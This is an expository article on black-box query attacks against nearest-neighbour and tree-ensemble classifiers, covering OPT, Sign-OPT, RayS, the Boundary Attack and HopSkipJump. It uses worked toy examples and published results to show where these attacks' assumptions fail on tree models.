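# Black-Box Query Attacks on Nearest-Neighbour and Tree-Ensemble Classifiers

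## Classifiers without gradients, and what an attacker can see

An adversarial example is an input that is close to another input but gets a different label from a classifier. Most research on adversarial examples has dealt with neural networks, where an attacker who can read the network computes the gradient of a loss function and follows it to a nearby input that the network misclassifies. Nearest-neighbour classifiers, decision trees and tree ensembles have no useful gradient, but an attacker can still submit inputs to them and use the answers to search for a small change that alters the prediction. Each submission together with its answer is a query, and this kind of attack is called a query attack.

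Tree models are worth attacking because so much data comes in tables, and *Boundary on the Table* (2025) reports that gradient-boosted trees and other ensembles remain dominant on tabular tasks. Rajhans and Khawarev (2026), in *Beyond Gradient-Based Attacks*, tested these models on phishing and network-intrusion data, where attackers have an obvious reason to want a misclassification.

### From an input to a label

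All the models discussed here take a list of numbers, the features, and return one of a fixed set of classes. The k-nearest-neighbour classifier (k-NN) stores its training examples. To classify a new input, it finds the k closest stored examples and returns the most common label among them. *Robustness for Non-Parametric Classification* (Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues, 2020) groups k-NN with tree models as non-parametric classifiers, meaning models whose output depends on training data near the input.

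Each internal node of a decision tree compares one feature of the input with a threshold. The input goes left if the value is at or below the threshold and right otherwise, until it reaches a leaf, which holds the prediction.

Take a phishing detector that is a tree with two splits, on two features that run from 0 to 1. The root compares x₁ with 0.5, and the node to its right compares x₂ with 0.3. That makes three leaves:

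| Leaf | Inputs that reach it | Label |
|---|---|---|
| A | x₁ ≤ 0.5 | phishing |
| B | x₁ > 0.5 and x₂ ≤ 0.3 | phishing |
| C | x₁ > 0.5 and x₂ > 0.3 | legitimate |

The input (0.4, 0.1) lands in leaf A. Raising x₁ to 0.45 or even 0.4999 changes nothing. Raising it to 0.51 moves the input to leaf B, where the label is still "phishing". The label flips only when x₂ also passes 0.3. *Robustness Verification of Tree-based Models* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2019) describes each leaf by its box, the set of inputs that reach it, with one interval per feature. The prediction is constant inside a box and can change only at an edge.

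A tree ensemble combines the outputs of many trees. A random forest averages them. A gradient-boosted decision tree model (GBDT) trains its trees in sequence, each one correcting the total so far, and adds their outputs. For two classes, Chen and colleagues describe both models with the same rule, which adds the values of the leaves that the input reaches, one per tree, and takes the label from the sign of the sum.

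The example becomes a small GBDT if leaf A has the value −1, B has −0.2 and C has +0.5, and a second tree adds −0.3 when x₂ is at most 0.6 and +0.8 otherwise. A negative total means phishing. The input (0.4, 0.1) now scores −1.3. Crossing x₁ = 0.5 raises the score to −0.5, and then crossing x₂ = 0.3 raises it to +0.2, which changes the label to "legitimate". The two trees divide the square into five regions, each the overlap of one box from each tree. The score is constant within each region.

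Nearest-neighbour classifiers also divide the input space into regions, but the regions have different shapes. For k = 1, each region is a Voronoi cell, which contains every point closer to one stored example than to any other. For k = 3, each region contains the inputs that share the same three nearest neighbours. With straight-line distance, these regions are convex, as tree boxes are, and Yang and colleagues base their attacks on this shared property.

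### Distortion and the robustness radius

The distance between the original input and the adversarial example is the distortion, and its size depends on the norm. The l1 norm adds up the absolute changes to all features. The l2 norm is the straight-line distance. The l-infinity norm is the largest absolute change to any single feature. In the example, the attacker has to move x₁ by 0.1 and x₂ by 0.2, so the distortion is 0.3 in l1, about 0.22 in l2 and 0.2 in l-infinity. A hundred further features could each move by 0.2 without increasing the l-infinity distortion, so quite different attacks do well under different norms.

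The smallest distortion that changes the label is the robustness radius of the classifier f at the input x. In the notation of Yang and colleagues:

ρ(f, x) = min { ‖x − x′‖ : f(x′) ≠ f(x) }

For a single tree, this is easy to compute by measuring how far the input lies outside the box of each leaf with a different label, on every feature, and keeping the nearest leaf. (The corner point (0.5, 0.3) still belongs to leaf A, so the attacker has to go slightly beyond it. The distance can be arbitrarily close to 0.2 but must exceed it.) For an ensemble, finding the exact minimum is hard in general because the boxes of different trees overlap in so many ways.

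The definition compares the model's answer with its earlier answer, not with the true label. If the model misclassified x originally, changing its answer may well correct the error. Yang and colleagues avoid this problem by attacking only test inputs that the model classifies correctly.

Interpreting a radius also requires knowing the scale of the features. Zhang, Zhang and Hsieh (2020), in *An Efficient Adversarial Attack for Tree Ensembles*, and Yang's group both scale every feature to run from 0 to 1. Rajhans and Khawarev divide by the standard deviation instead, so a distortion of 0.3 in their results is three tenths of a standard deviation and is not directly comparable with a distortion of 0.3 from the other two groups.

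### Why there is no gradient to follow

The scores that a neural network computes for each class vary continuously with the input. An attacker can therefore write down a loss such as

L(x) = Z_y(x) − max Z_i(x), with the maximum over all classes i other than y,

where Z_i is the score of class i and y is the current label. The loss drops below zero when another class overtakes y. Its gradient gives the direction in which it changes fastest, and a network's structure makes that gradient cheap to compute. The simplest gradient attack, the fast gradient sign method, moves every feature by a fixed amount ε up or down, according to the sign of its entry in the gradient. Stronger attacks repeat smaller steps of the same kind.

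The same attack fails on the small GBDT. The score is −1.3 at (0.4, 0.1) and everywhere in its neighbourhood, so both derivatives are zero, the sign of zero is zero, and the attack returns its input unchanged. On the line x₁ = 0.5 the score jumps from −1.3 to −0.5 and has no derivative. The gradient is therefore zero almost everywhere and undefined elsewhere. *Query-Efficient Hard-label Black-box Attack* (Cheng, Le and colleagues, 2018) points out that gradient attacks fail on GBDTs even when the attacker has every split and every leaf value.

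A label is a step function of the input whatever model produces it, because it is either one class or another. An attacker who sees only a neural network's labels therefore faces the same difficulty as one attacking a tree, since the output stays constant across a region and then changes abruptly. Cheng and colleagues designed their method for neural networks that return only labels, and could then run it on a GBDT because it never relied on the classifier having a gradient. Being able to run such methods on trees doesn't establish how well they work there.

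Trees and nearest-neighbour models lack usable gradients by construction, but this does not protect them from attack. Some neural-network defences contained steps that cannot be differentiated, and gradient attacks on them failed. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) calls the nonexistent or incorrect gradients of such a defence "shattered gradients", and counts the effect among the ways of hiding gradient information without removing the adversarial examples.

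### Four levels of access

An attacker sees at least the label. Attacks that use only the label are called hard-label attacks, or decision-based attacks in *Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks* (Brendel, Rauber and Bethge, 2017). In the GBDT example, an attacker who moves x₁ from 0.4 to 0.6 gets "phishing" both times and cannot tell that x₁ has crossed an edge.

An attacker who also receives scores or class probabilities can mount a score-based attack. The same move now changes the score from −1.3 to −0.5, so the attacker can see progress even though the label stays the same. Between edges, the scores give the attacker no more information than the label does.

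The literature has shifted on how often real systems return scores. Brendel and colleagues argued in 2017 that deployed systems rarely do. In *SoK*, a 2023 survey of 164 attacks on image classifiers, Suya, Suri and colleagues say that most commercial prediction services return confidence values for the few most likely classes. In a two-class task such as phishing detection, the top probability determines the other, so returning it alone gives an attacker both.

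Seeing a neural network's scores helps an attacker a great deal. Suya and colleagues report that the best hard-label attack reached 20% success after 10,000 queries, while attacks with all the scores succeeded nearly every time. But when the service returned only the top score, a hard-label attack that ignored the score mostly beat the attacks designed to use it. More information helps only if the attack can use it well, which is far from certain when a model's scores move in steps.

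An attacker with white-box access can read the splits and leaf values of a tree ensemble, or the stored training points that make up a k-NN model. This difference matters when comparing attacks. One attack that Yang and colleagues propose starts from training examples near the input, so against a forest it needs the training data as well as the trees.

The strongest attacker has white-box access and enough computation to find the smallest perturbation that changes the classifier's prediction. An exact attack comes with a proof that no closer adversarial example exists, so its distortion equals the robustness radius. Real attackers are unlikely to run exact attacks on large ensembles, but these attacks serve as the benchmark for all others.

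Attackers who see only labels can also train a substitute model on the target's answers, use full access to the substitute's internals to craft an adversarial example, and try that example on the target. Training the substitute also requires queries, and the attack may fail because the two models may classify the example differently.

### An attack measures from above

If an attack returns an input x′ with a different label at distortion 0.35, the robustness radius is at most 0.35. It may be 0.34 or 0.02, and the attack doesn't reveal which. Every successful attack gives an upper bound on the radius, but only an exact attack gives the radius itself. Verification gives a lower bound by computing a distance within which no adversarial example exists. Chen and colleagues developed such lower bounds for tree ensembles.

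A large average distortion may therefore mean either that the model is robust or that the attack is poor. Yang and colleagues call their measurements "empirical robustness" but warn that, when two attacks are compared on the same model, the one with the larger value is the worse attack.

Some researchers fix a maximum distortion instead and report how often the classifier is still right under attack. The bias is the same, because an attack that fails within the limit does not show that every attack would. (Carlini and colleagues advise, in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019), reporting distortion and not success rate for attacks that have no such limit.)

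The error can be very large. Rajhans and Khawarev used the XGBoost library to train a GBDT on phishing data, then attacked it with several methods. They report the model's accuracy averaged over a range of permitted distortions, from zero to 0.3 standard deviations per feature. ZOO is a score-based attack that estimates a gradient from small differences in the model's output. Under ZOO, the average accuracy was 0.980, against 0.981 with no attack, so a test with ZOO alone would have made the model look almost invulnerable. Square Attack, which tries random changes and keeps those that help, reduced the average to 0.362.

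ZOO failed despite having a larger query budget than Square Attack, so the imbalance does not weaken the comparison as it normally would. By the formula in the paper, ZOO had 980 queries per input at each distortion limit on this 48-feature dataset, and Square Attack had 150.

*Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations* (2022) proposes a partial test for weak attacks, which alters the defended model so that it must have an adversarial example within the limit and then runs the same attack again. If the attack misses that example, its failure on the original model is no evidence of robustness. If the attack finds it, the attack may still be too weak, because the planted example may be easier to find than a natural one. For small trees and 1-NN, an exact attack can determine directly whether an adversarial example exists within the limit, which is an advantage these models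 have over neural networks.

### Queries and running time

Query attacks are usually judged by how many queries they need. Suya and colleagues note that the model's owner may charge for each query and that a long series of queries raises the risk of detection. The counts are often high. Cheng and colleagues found adversarial examples for a GBDT within 30,000 queries, which is easy to run against a model on the attacker's own machine but a lot to send to a monitored service.

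A query count doesn't measure how much computation an attacker does between queries. Suya and colleagues compared two hard-label attacks on an image classifier. One chooses each new query by fitting a statistical model to all earlier answers, and it had the higher success rate when queries were few. The other, RayS, does very little computation of its own and performed much better when the attacks were compared by running time.

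Comparing black-box with white-box attacks is even harder, because a white-box attack has no natural unit that corresponds to a query. At each step, the white-box method of Zhang and colleagues examines the regions next to its current one, which number about 368 on a 400-tree model for handwritten digits. Most of these regions differ from the current one in the leaf of a single tree, so the program adjusts only one of the 400 terms in the sum, and the whole step takes about as much computation as one ordinary prediction. Counting the step as one query or as 368 is an arbitrary choice. The two hard-label attacks in the same comparison need between 100 and 632 full predictions per step.

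Zhang and colleagues therefore compare running times. They gave the query attacks a fast multi-threaded implementation of the target model. On one image dataset, these attacks spent between 57% and 73% of their time inside the model's library, so their running times depend largely on the number of queries and how long each local prediction takes. Queries take much longer over a network, so such timings understate how long a query attack would take against a remote model.

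## Searching over directions with label queries: OPT and Sign-OPT

The Boundary Attack of Brendel and colleagues, an early hard-label attack, takes random steps along the edge of the region with the wrong label, which uses a great many queries. Cheng and colleagues developed OPT, an attack that searches over directions instead of inputs, and used it to obtain the first hard-label results on boosted trees.

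### A distance in place of a label

Draw a ray from the original input x in some direction θ and follow it until the label changes. The length travelled is the boundary distance:

g(θ) = min { λ > 0 : f(x + λθ/‖θ‖) ≠ f(x) }

The formula divides θ by its length, so only the direction matters. If the label never changes along a ray, *Boosting Ray Search Procedure of Hard-label Attacks with Transfer-based Priors* (Ma, Xu and colleagues, 2025) sets g to infinity. An attacker who wants a particular wrong label t replaces the condition with f = t.

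Every adversarial example lies on some ray from x, so the smallest value of g over all directions is the robustness radius in the l2 norm. The attacker can therefore minimise g without missing a closer adversarial example. This makes the search easier because g is a real number that usually changes only a little when the direction changes a little. An attacker who sees only labels can't rank two adversarial examples with the same wrong label, but can compare their directions by computing g for each.

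A tree with a single split is enough to see this. Put the input at the origin and let the label flip where x₁ exceeds 3. A ray at an angle φ to the x₁ axis reaches the split at a distance

g = 3 / cos φ

which is 3.46 at 30 degrees, 3.05 at 10 degrees and 3 at 0 degrees. The label gives no hint of where to go, but at 30 degrees g has a slope of 2 per radian, and following it downhill leads straight to the nearest adversarial example. (At 90 degrees and beyond, the ray never reaches the split and g is infinite.)

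### Measuring the distance with labels

The attacker has no formula for g but can measure it in two stages. First, a coarse search queries points at distances α, 2α, 3α and so on along the ray until the label changes, which means the boundary lies between the last two points. A binary search then queries the midpoint of that interval, keeps the half whose ends have different labels, and repeats until the interval is narrower than a chosen tolerance.

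Suppose the attacker in the one-split example already knows that the point at distance 8 along the 30-degree ray has the other label. The query at distance 4 also returns the other label, so the boundary lies between 0 and 4. The queries at 2 and 3 return the original label, and the query at 3.5 returns the other one. Each query halves the interval, so after 10 queries its width is 8/1024, or about 0.008, which is below a tolerance of 0.01. The search returns the upper end of the interval, 3.469, because that point is known to have the other label. The exact distance to the boundary is 3.464.

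A binary search finds a change of label, but not necessarily the first one on the ray. If the ray enters a region with the wrong label, leaves it and later enters another, the search can discard the nearer region. The coarse search prevents this only for regions at least as wide as its step size α, since a thinner region can fall between two queries. An ensemble of several hundred trees can easily contain regions that thin.

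The coarse search also needs a direction that reaches another label. Cheng and colleagues suggest pointing θ at a known example of another class, because the search then finds another label by the time it reaches that example. Someone attacking a phishing detector could point θ at any page that the detector accepts. In their own experiments, Cheng and colleagues drew 100 random directions and kept the one with the smallest g.

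Later measurements take fewer queries because the direction changes only slightly between them. The program starts at the last known distance, moves outward or inward by 1% at a time until the label changes, and then runs a binary search within that narrow interval.

### From distances to a step

With g measurable, any method that minimises a function from its values alone will do. Cheng and colleagues chose the random gradient-free method. It draws a random Gaussian vector u, nudges the direction by a small multiple β of it, and computes

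ĝ = [g(θ + βu) − g(θ)] / β · u

The fraction is the slope of g along u. Multiplying it by u gives a vector along which g increases, and the attack moves θ the opposite way. A single u gives only one component of the gradient, but the average of these vectors over many random choices of u approaches the full gradient.

In the one-split example, the 30-degree direction θ = (0.866, 0.5) has a boundary distance g of 3.4641. With u = (0, 1) and β = 0.005, the value Cheng and colleagues use, the nudged direction is (0.866, 0.505) and its boundary distance is 3.4728. The quotient (3.4728 − 3.4641)/0.005 is 1.74, so ĝ is (0, 1.74). A step of size 0.2 against ĝ gives the direction (0.866, 0.152), which reduces the angle to about 10 degrees and g to 3.05.

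The two distances in that calculation differ by 0.0087, which is less than the earlier tolerance of 0.01, so a binary search that coarse would be too inaccurate to estimate the slope. Measuring g to within 0.0001 from a nearby starting value takes about 11 queries here: one at the old distance, one slightly further out, and nine to shrink the bracket.

A single random vector also gives a very noisy estimate when there are many features, so Cheng and colleagues average 20 of them. Each vector takes 11 queries, so the attack uses about 220 before it first moves. They tested other numbers of vectors on a neural network trained on MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits. With one vector per estimate, the attack stopped at an average l2 distortion of 2.05 after about 9,800 queries. With five it reached 1.06 after about 60,000, and with 20 it reached 1.01 after about 126,000. Using 25 brought almost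 no improvement over 20.

Each iteration ends with a line search, which tries several step sizes and measures g for each. This uses more queries, but it spares the attacker from tuning the step size by hand and makes the attack more stable.

All of this concerns the l2 norm. Measuring distances in the l-infinity norm instead makes g harder to minimise, because the distance depends only on the largest change and small changes to the other features have no effect. Cheng and colleagues therefore fix a limit ε in advance and minimise a penalty, the sum over all features of the squared amount by which the change exceeds ε. The penalty is zero once every change is within ε, so the search can stop at an adversarial example that is within the limit but not the nearest.

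### What the convergence result assumes

Nesterov and Spokoiny had already analysed the random gradient-free method for functions whose values are known exactly. Cheng and colleagues extended the proof to values with a small binary-search error. They proved that, for d features, O(d/δ²) iterations bring the average squared length of the gradient of g down to δ². Each iteration takes hundreds of queries.

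The theorem assumes that g has a Lipschitz-continuous gradient, meaning that the gradient changes by at most L times the change in direction. It also assumes that g has a finite minimum, that β is at most δ/(dL), and that the binary-search error is of order βδ². Even under these assumptions, a small gradient means only that g is nearly flat at that point, which may be only a local minimum.

The small phishing detector, the GBDT with two trees, violates the assumption about the gradient. Its input was (0.4, 0.1), and the label changed only when x₁ passed 0.5 and x₂ passed 0.3. A ray has to clear both thresholds, so for upward angles φ from the x₁ axis

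g = max(0.1 / cos φ, 0.2 / sin φ)

as long as the ray clears both before a feature reaches its upper limit of 1. The minimum is 0.224, at 63.4 degrees, where the ray passes through the corner (0.5, 0.3). On one side of that angle g falls at 0.11 per radian, and on the other it rises at 0.45. The minimum is a kink, so g has no gradient there, and nowhere else is its slope closer to zero than 0.11. With δ set to 0.1, the theorem would guarantee an average squared gradient of at most 0.01, but no direction has a squared gradient below 0.0125.

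This is normal for a tree model. Whenever the nearest adversarial example requires crossing two thresholds at once, it sits at a corner and g has a kink at its minimum. Cheng and colleagues add that the same approach gives O(d²/δ³) iterations when g is Lipschitz-continuous but not smooth. That result would have to apply to a smoothed copy of g, averaged over nearby directions, because g has no gradient at a kink. It would still not cover discontinuous functions.

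### Whether the distance is continuous on trees

Cheng and colleagues say that g is usually continuous, and it is in their plot for a GBDT with two features. But g can jump in general. Suppose the one-split tree has one more leaf, which flips the label inside the small box where x₁ and x₂ both lie between 1 and 2. A ray at 26 degrees passes just below the box and reaches the split at x₁ = 3 at a distance of 3.34. A ray at 27 degrees hits the corner of the box at a distance of 2.20, so turning the ray by one degree reduces g by a third.

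The function g jumps wherever a ray grazes a corner like this one. It can also jump when a ray grazes a bulge in a neural network's boundary, and Ma and colleagues call g only "locally continuous". But a tree ensemble has many boxes, and each box with the wrong label can add a jump where its edge lies in front of another region.

The effect depends on which side the attack approaches from. If the current direction is 26 degrees, the program starts measuring the 27-degree direction at the old distance, 3.34. The label there is still the original one, so the program moves outward by 1%, finds the split and returns 3.37. It misses the box at 2.20 because it doesn't search inward. The measured function is smoother than g only because it leaves out this nearer adversarial example.

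If the current direction is 27 degrees, the measurement at 26 degrees begins at 2.20 and takes 42 outward moves to find the next change of label. A nudge that just crosses the edge changes g by about 1.1. Dividing this change by β = 0.005 gives a slope of more than 200, compared with between 4 and 5 beside the edge. One such value can outweigh the other 19 in the average. The line search prevents a disastrous step. Ma and colleagues cap the length of the estimated gradient in their attack because finite differences sometimes make it very large.

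OPT can therefore run on trees, and the argument for it holds as long as the directions it searches meet the boundary on the same flat piece. Its convergence theorem does not apply to trees.

### The first results on boosted trees

Cheng and colleagues trained two GBDTs with the LightGBM library. One classified particle-collision data from the HIGGS dataset into two classes, using 255 trees with up to 500 leaves each. The other recognised MNIST digits, using 100 trees with up to 100 leaves each. The MNIST model was 98.09% accurate. The HIGGS model had an AUC of 0.8457, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Stopping the attack at different points gave these averages:

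| Model | Queries per input | Average l2 distortion |
|---|---|---|
| HIGGS | 4,229 | 0.3458 |
| HIGGS | 11,139 | 0.2179 |
| HIGGS | 29,598 | 0.1704 |
| MNIST | 5,125 | 0.6113 |
| MNIST | 11,858 | 0.5576 |
| MNIST | 32,230 | 0.5505 |

The MNIST figure is an upper bound, which is enough to show that the model is vulnerable. Pixel values run from 0 to 1, and a distortion of 0.55 spread evenly over 784 pixels changes each by about 0.02, which nobody would notice. The HIGGS figure is harder to interpret because Cheng and colleagues give the scale of their images but not of the HIGGS features.

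These results don't show how close the attacks came to the minimum distortion, because Cheng and colleagues had no exact minimum to compare with and ran no other attack on the trees. On MNIST, the last 20,000 queries reduced the distortion by only 1.3%, which could mean that the attack had nearly reached the robustness radius or that it had got stuck well above it. On HIGGS, the distortion was still falling when the attack stopped.

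The OPT paper gives much more evidence for neural networks than for trees. Carlini and Wagner's white-box gradient attack reached an average distortion of 0.99 on the paper's MNIST network, and OPT came within 2% of that. Trying 300,000 random directions per image produced an adversarial example within a distortion of 1.0 for only 2% of the images, so following the slope of g clearly helped. Neither comparison shows how well following the slope works on a tree.

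### Sign-OPT

Most of OPT's queries go into measuring g precisely, 20 times per estimate, just to find out how steeply it rises or falls along random vectors. Cheng, Singh and colleagues (2019), in *Sign-OPT*, keep only the sign of each slope, and the sign costs a single query. The attacker already knows g(θ), so the attack queries the point at exactly that distance in the nudged direction:

x + g(θ) · (θ + εu) / ‖θ + εu‖

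Here ε is a small number with the same role as β. If the label at this point has changed, the boundary is closer on the new ray, and the sign is −1. If the label has not changed, the attack takes the boundary to be further away and records +1. In the one-split example, the distance at 30 degrees is 3.46. At the same distance on the 29-degree ray, x₁ is 3.03 and the label has changed. On the 31-degree ray, x₁ is 2.97 and the label has not changed. These two queries show that the angle should decrease.

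Sign-OPT draws Q random vectors, multiplies each by its sign, averages the results and steps in the opposite direction. It uses the same line search as OPT and measures g the same way after each step. Cheng and colleagues chose Q = 200 after trying several values on a few images. Smaller values delayed progress and larger ones slowed each update, but the final distortion was about the same. They also tried treating the 200 signs as constraints and finding the shortest vector that satisfies them all, as a support vector machine does, and this performed almost identically.

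Ma and colleagues say that using signs greatly reduces the accuracy of the gradient. Their own analysis suggests a milder verdict. They measure accuracy by γ, the cosine of the angle between the estimate and the true gradient, which is 1 for a perfect estimate and 0 for a useless one. For q random directions at right angles to one another,

E[γ²] = (1/d) · (2(q − 1)/π + 1)

A CIFAR-10 colour image has 3,072 inputs, so 200 signs give a γ of about 0.20. Exact slopes along the same 200 directions would give about 0.26, but would take roughly 11 times as many queries. With about as many queries as the 200 signs need, OPT measures only 20 exact slopes, which give a much worse direction, with a γ of about 0.08.

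On tabular data such as HIGGS, which has 28 features, the value of Q that suited images is probably larger than necessary. In 28 dimensions, the signs from 200 random directions would recover a smooth gradient with a γ of about 0.9. The limited number of directions therefore adds little noise, and the main source of error is the shape of the boundary.

A −1 is always correct, because a changed label at distance g(θ) proves that the new boundary distance is no larger. On a tree, a +1 is less reliable, because it is correct only if no region with another label lies closer on the same ray. In the example with the box, the attack moves from 26 to 27 degrees and queries the point at distance 3.34. It finds the original label and records +1, although g has dropped to 2.20. The queried point lies beyond the box, so the query misses it, as OPT's local measurement does.

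### The measured saving, and where it was measured

Cheng and colleagues report that Sign-OPT needs five to ten times fewer queries than earlier hard-label attacks, OPT included. The average l2 distortions in their direct comparison were:

| Target | Queries | OPT | Sign-OPT |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST network | 4,000 | 3.65 | 1.54 |
| MNIST network | 14,000 | 1.76 | 1.09 |
| CIFAR-10 network | 4,000 | 0.77 | 0.26 |
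| CIFAR-10 network | 12,000 | 0.33 | 0.13 |
| ImageNet network | 30,000 | 16.77 | 2.99 |
| ImageNet network | 160,000 | 4.27 | 1.21 |

Sign-OPT did better with 4,000 queries than OPT with 14,000 on MNIST, and better with 30,000 than OPT with 160,000 on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. All three targets were convolutional neural networks. The comparison included no tree ensemble or nearest-neighbour classifier, although OPT had already been tested on GBDTs. Zhang and colleagues later ran Sign-OPT on large tree ensembles, where the perturbations it found were far larger than the minimum.

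On CIFAR-10, Sign-OPT's 0.13 beat the 0.25 average of Carlini and Wagner's white-box attack. But in the OPT experiments, the same white-box attack reached 0.10 on a network of the same design, after one of the attack's parameters was tuned separately for every image. The white-box attack was probably weaker than it could have been in the later comparison, so a hard-label attack that appears to beat it may still be some way from the robustness radius.

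Sign-OPT has a convergence theorem too. It assumes that g is smooth, that its gradient has a bounded length, and that the noise in the estimates is symmetric with a single peak. After T iterations, the expected length of the gradient is

O(√d/√T + d/√Q)

Only the first term shrinks as the attack continues. The second depends on Q, the number of signs used in each update, and is about 55 for 784 pixels and Q = 200, before multiplying by the unknown constant. The theorem therefore guarantees a nearly flat point only if Q grows roughly with the square of the number of features. In practice, Q hardly affected the final distortion, so the bound is clearly pessimistic, and it doesn't explain why the attack works as well as it does.

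Xu, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Improving the Convergence Rate of Ray Search Optimization for Query-Efficient Hard-Label Attacks*, prove faster rates of O((ln T)/T) for Sign-OPT and O(1/T²) for an idealised version with momentum, which also uses the directions of earlier steps. These rates require g to be convex as well as smooth, and g is not convex even for the one-split tree. The vectors (0.1, 0) and (10, 20) have boundary distances of 3 and 6.71. If g were convex, its value at their midpoint would be at most 4.85, but it is 6.65. In their experiments, all on image networks, the basic momentum version had mixed results. After 10,000 queries, it reduced the average distortion on one ImageNet network from 9.90 to 7.21, but on another it did slightly worse than Sign-OPT (9.30 against 8.79).

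An attack can also minimise g without estimating its gradient. *RayS* (Chen and Gu, 2020) considers only directions in which every feature moves by the same amount, up or down. It flips the signs of a group of features and then, like Sign-OPT, uses one query to check the label at the current best distance along the new direction. If the label is still the original one, the attack discards the direction. Otherwise it runs a binary search to find how much closer the boundary is. These directions suit the l-infinity norm, because moving every feature by a given amount produces the same l-infinity distance as moving only one.

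RayS doesn't use gradients, so kinks in g don't harm it, but its one-query check can miss a nearer box, as Sign-OPT's can. Chen and Gu designed it for neural networks. Part of its efficiency comes from flipping blocks of neighbouring pixels together, but the columns of a table have no natural neighbours to group in this way.

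## Following the decision boundary, and getting stuck on it

OPT, Sign-OPT and RayS all rotate a ray around the original input. The Boundary Attack of Brendel and colleagues and its successor HopSkipJump instead start from an input that the model already misclassifies and move it towards the original along the decision boundary, the surface where the label changes. All five attacks reduce the distance to the original in steps, so each can stop at a point that is closer to the original than nearby adversarial examples but farther than the nearest one overall, and tree ensembles have many such points.

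### The Boundary Attack

The attack can start from any misclassified input. For images, Brendel and colleagues draw random pixel values until the model returns a different label. The program then draws a random Gaussian vector, scales it to a fraction δ of the current distance from the original, and projects the result onto the sphere around the original. This sideways move leaves the distance unchanged. If the new point still has the wrong label, the program also moves inward by a fraction ε of the distance and queries again. It keeps the result if the label is still wrong, and otherwise goes back and draws another vector.

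The program adjusts both fractions during the attack. Where the boundary is nearly flat, about half of the sideways moves should stay on the misclassified side. The program reduces δ if far fewer do and increases it if half or more do. It adjusts ε in the same way, based on the success rate of the inward moves, and the attack has converged when ε approaches zero.

In the same one-split tree, the input is at the origin and the label flips where x₁ exceeds 3. If the walk starts at (3, 1.73), it is 3.46 from the input. The circle of that radius around the input crosses the split there, so sideways moves succeed in one direction and fail in the other, and the walk slides along the split towards (3, 0). At (3, 0) the circle only touches the split, so every sideways move fails, both step sizes shrink, and the attack stops at the correct answer.

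The walk uses only labels, so it works on trees without modification, but Brendel and colleagues tested it only on image classifiers. On ResNet-50, a standard ImageNet network, it needed about 1.2 million predictions per image, while Carlini and Wagner's white-box attack needed 16,000 predictions and as many gradient computations. Much of the waste comes from discarding failed moves, even though each one contains information about where the boundary lies.

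### HopSkipJump

Chen, Jordan and Wainwright (2019), in *HopSkipJumpAttack*, use the failed moves as well as the successful ones to estimate the boundary's normal, the direction at right angles to it. Each iteration has four stages:

1. A binary search between the misclassified point and the original finds a point just on the wrong side of the boundary.
2. The program queries B random points at a small distance δ from there and estimates the normal from their labels.
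3. It steps along the normal, deeper into the misclassified region. In iteration t, the step is the current distance divided by √t, and the program halves it until the new point has the wrong label.
4. Another binary search brings the point back towards the original until it reaches the boundary.

For the second stage, let u be a random unit vector, and let s be +1 if the point at distance δ along u has the wrong label and −1 if it has the original one. The estimate is

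n = 1/(B − 1) · Σ (s − s̄) u

where s̄ is the average of the B values of s. Vectors that lead into the misclassified region count positively and the others negatively, so the sum points into that region. Subtracting s̄ corrects for the binary search, which always stops slightly on the wrong side and so leaves too many values of +1. The first iteration uses 100 random vectors, and the number grows with √t.

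If the probe distance δ were very small, none of the probes would get back across the boundary, because a random unit vector in d dimensions has a component of only about 1/√d along the normal. Chen and colleagues set δ to 1/d of the distance from the original and, for the l2 norm, run the binary search to a relative precision of 1/d^1.5. On HIGGS, which has 28 features, the search takes eight queries.

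The one-split tree shows why stepping away from the original helps. From (3, 1.73), the first step has length 3.46 and leads to (6.46, 1.73). The line from there to the origin crosses the split at (3, 0.80), so the distance to the original drops from 3.46 to 3.11. The second iteration reduces it to 3.04.

Chen and colleagues compared HopSkipJump with the Boundary Attack and OPT on image networks. The median l2 distortions were:

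| Target | Queries | Boundary Attack | OPT | HopSkipJump |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST network | 1,000 | 6.14 | 6.79 | 2.46 |
| MNIST network | 20,000 | 1.50 | 2.07 | 1.48 |
| CIFAR-10 ResNet | 1,000 | 2.78 | 2.07 | 0.56 |
| CIFAR-10 ResNet | 20,000 | 0.27 | 0.29 | 0.13 |
| ImageNet ResNet | 1,000 | 36.86 | 33.60 | 9.75 |
| ImageNet ResNet | 20,000 | 2.71 | 5.26 | 0.84 |

The advantage is largest when queries are few. On MNIST, the Boundary Attack had almost caught up after 20,000.

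### The estimate on a face and at a corner

The boundary of a tree model consists of flat faces, each perpendicular to one feature's axis. On the face x₁ = 3, s is the sign of the first component of u. Averaging s·u over all directions in two dimensions gives (2/π, 0), or about (0.64, 0), because the second components cancel. On average, the estimate therefore points exactly along the true normal, as long as δ is small enough that the probes meet only this face. This makes the normal easier to estimate for trees than for neural networks, whose curved boundaries bias the estimate.

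The estimate is noisy when the number of queries is limited. On a flat face with 28 features, 100 random vectors give a cosine of about 0.8 between the estimate and the true normal. With 784 features, the cosine is about 0.3 and rises to 0.6 by the fortieth iteration, when the attack uses 632 vectors.

The decision boundary has no normal at a corner. In the small phishing GBDT, the label is "legitimate" only where x₁ exceeds 0.5 and x₂ exceeds 0.3, and the adversarial example nearest to the input (0.4, 0.1) lies at the corner of that region. A quarter of the directions from the corner lead into the region. The average of s·u over all directions is (1/π, 1/π), so the estimate points along the diagonal regardless of where the original input is.

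Stepping along this diagonal increases the distance. If the attack is at the corner in its first iteration, the step has length 0.224 and leads to (0.658, 0.458). The binary search then returns to the boundary at (0.544, 0.3), where the distance is 0.247, up from 0.224. The published algorithm continues from this new point even though it is farther away. With exact normals from then on, the next four distances are 0.278, 0.283, 0.232 and 0.277, because three of the four steps overshoot the corner and land on the other face. The overshoot shrinks only as fast as the step length, which is still 16% of the distance in the fortieth iteration. An attacker loses nothing by keeping the closest point found so far, but the queries spent moving back and forth between the faces are wasted.

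Corners where many thresholds meet are even worse. If an input has to pass k thresholds on k different features, only one direction in 2^k leads from the corner into the misclassified region. For k = 10 that is one in 1,024, and there is a 91% chance that 100 random probes all return the original label. Every s then equals s̄, and the formula returns the zero vector. A binary search will rarely land exactly on a corner, but an attack approaching one has this problem as soon as its probes can reach the corner's other faces. Large ensembles have many corners. When Zhang and colleagues attacked a 300-tree HIGGS model with their white-box method, which moves from box to box, its current point lay on the edges of boxes from 13.5 trees on average, though not all of those edges change the label.

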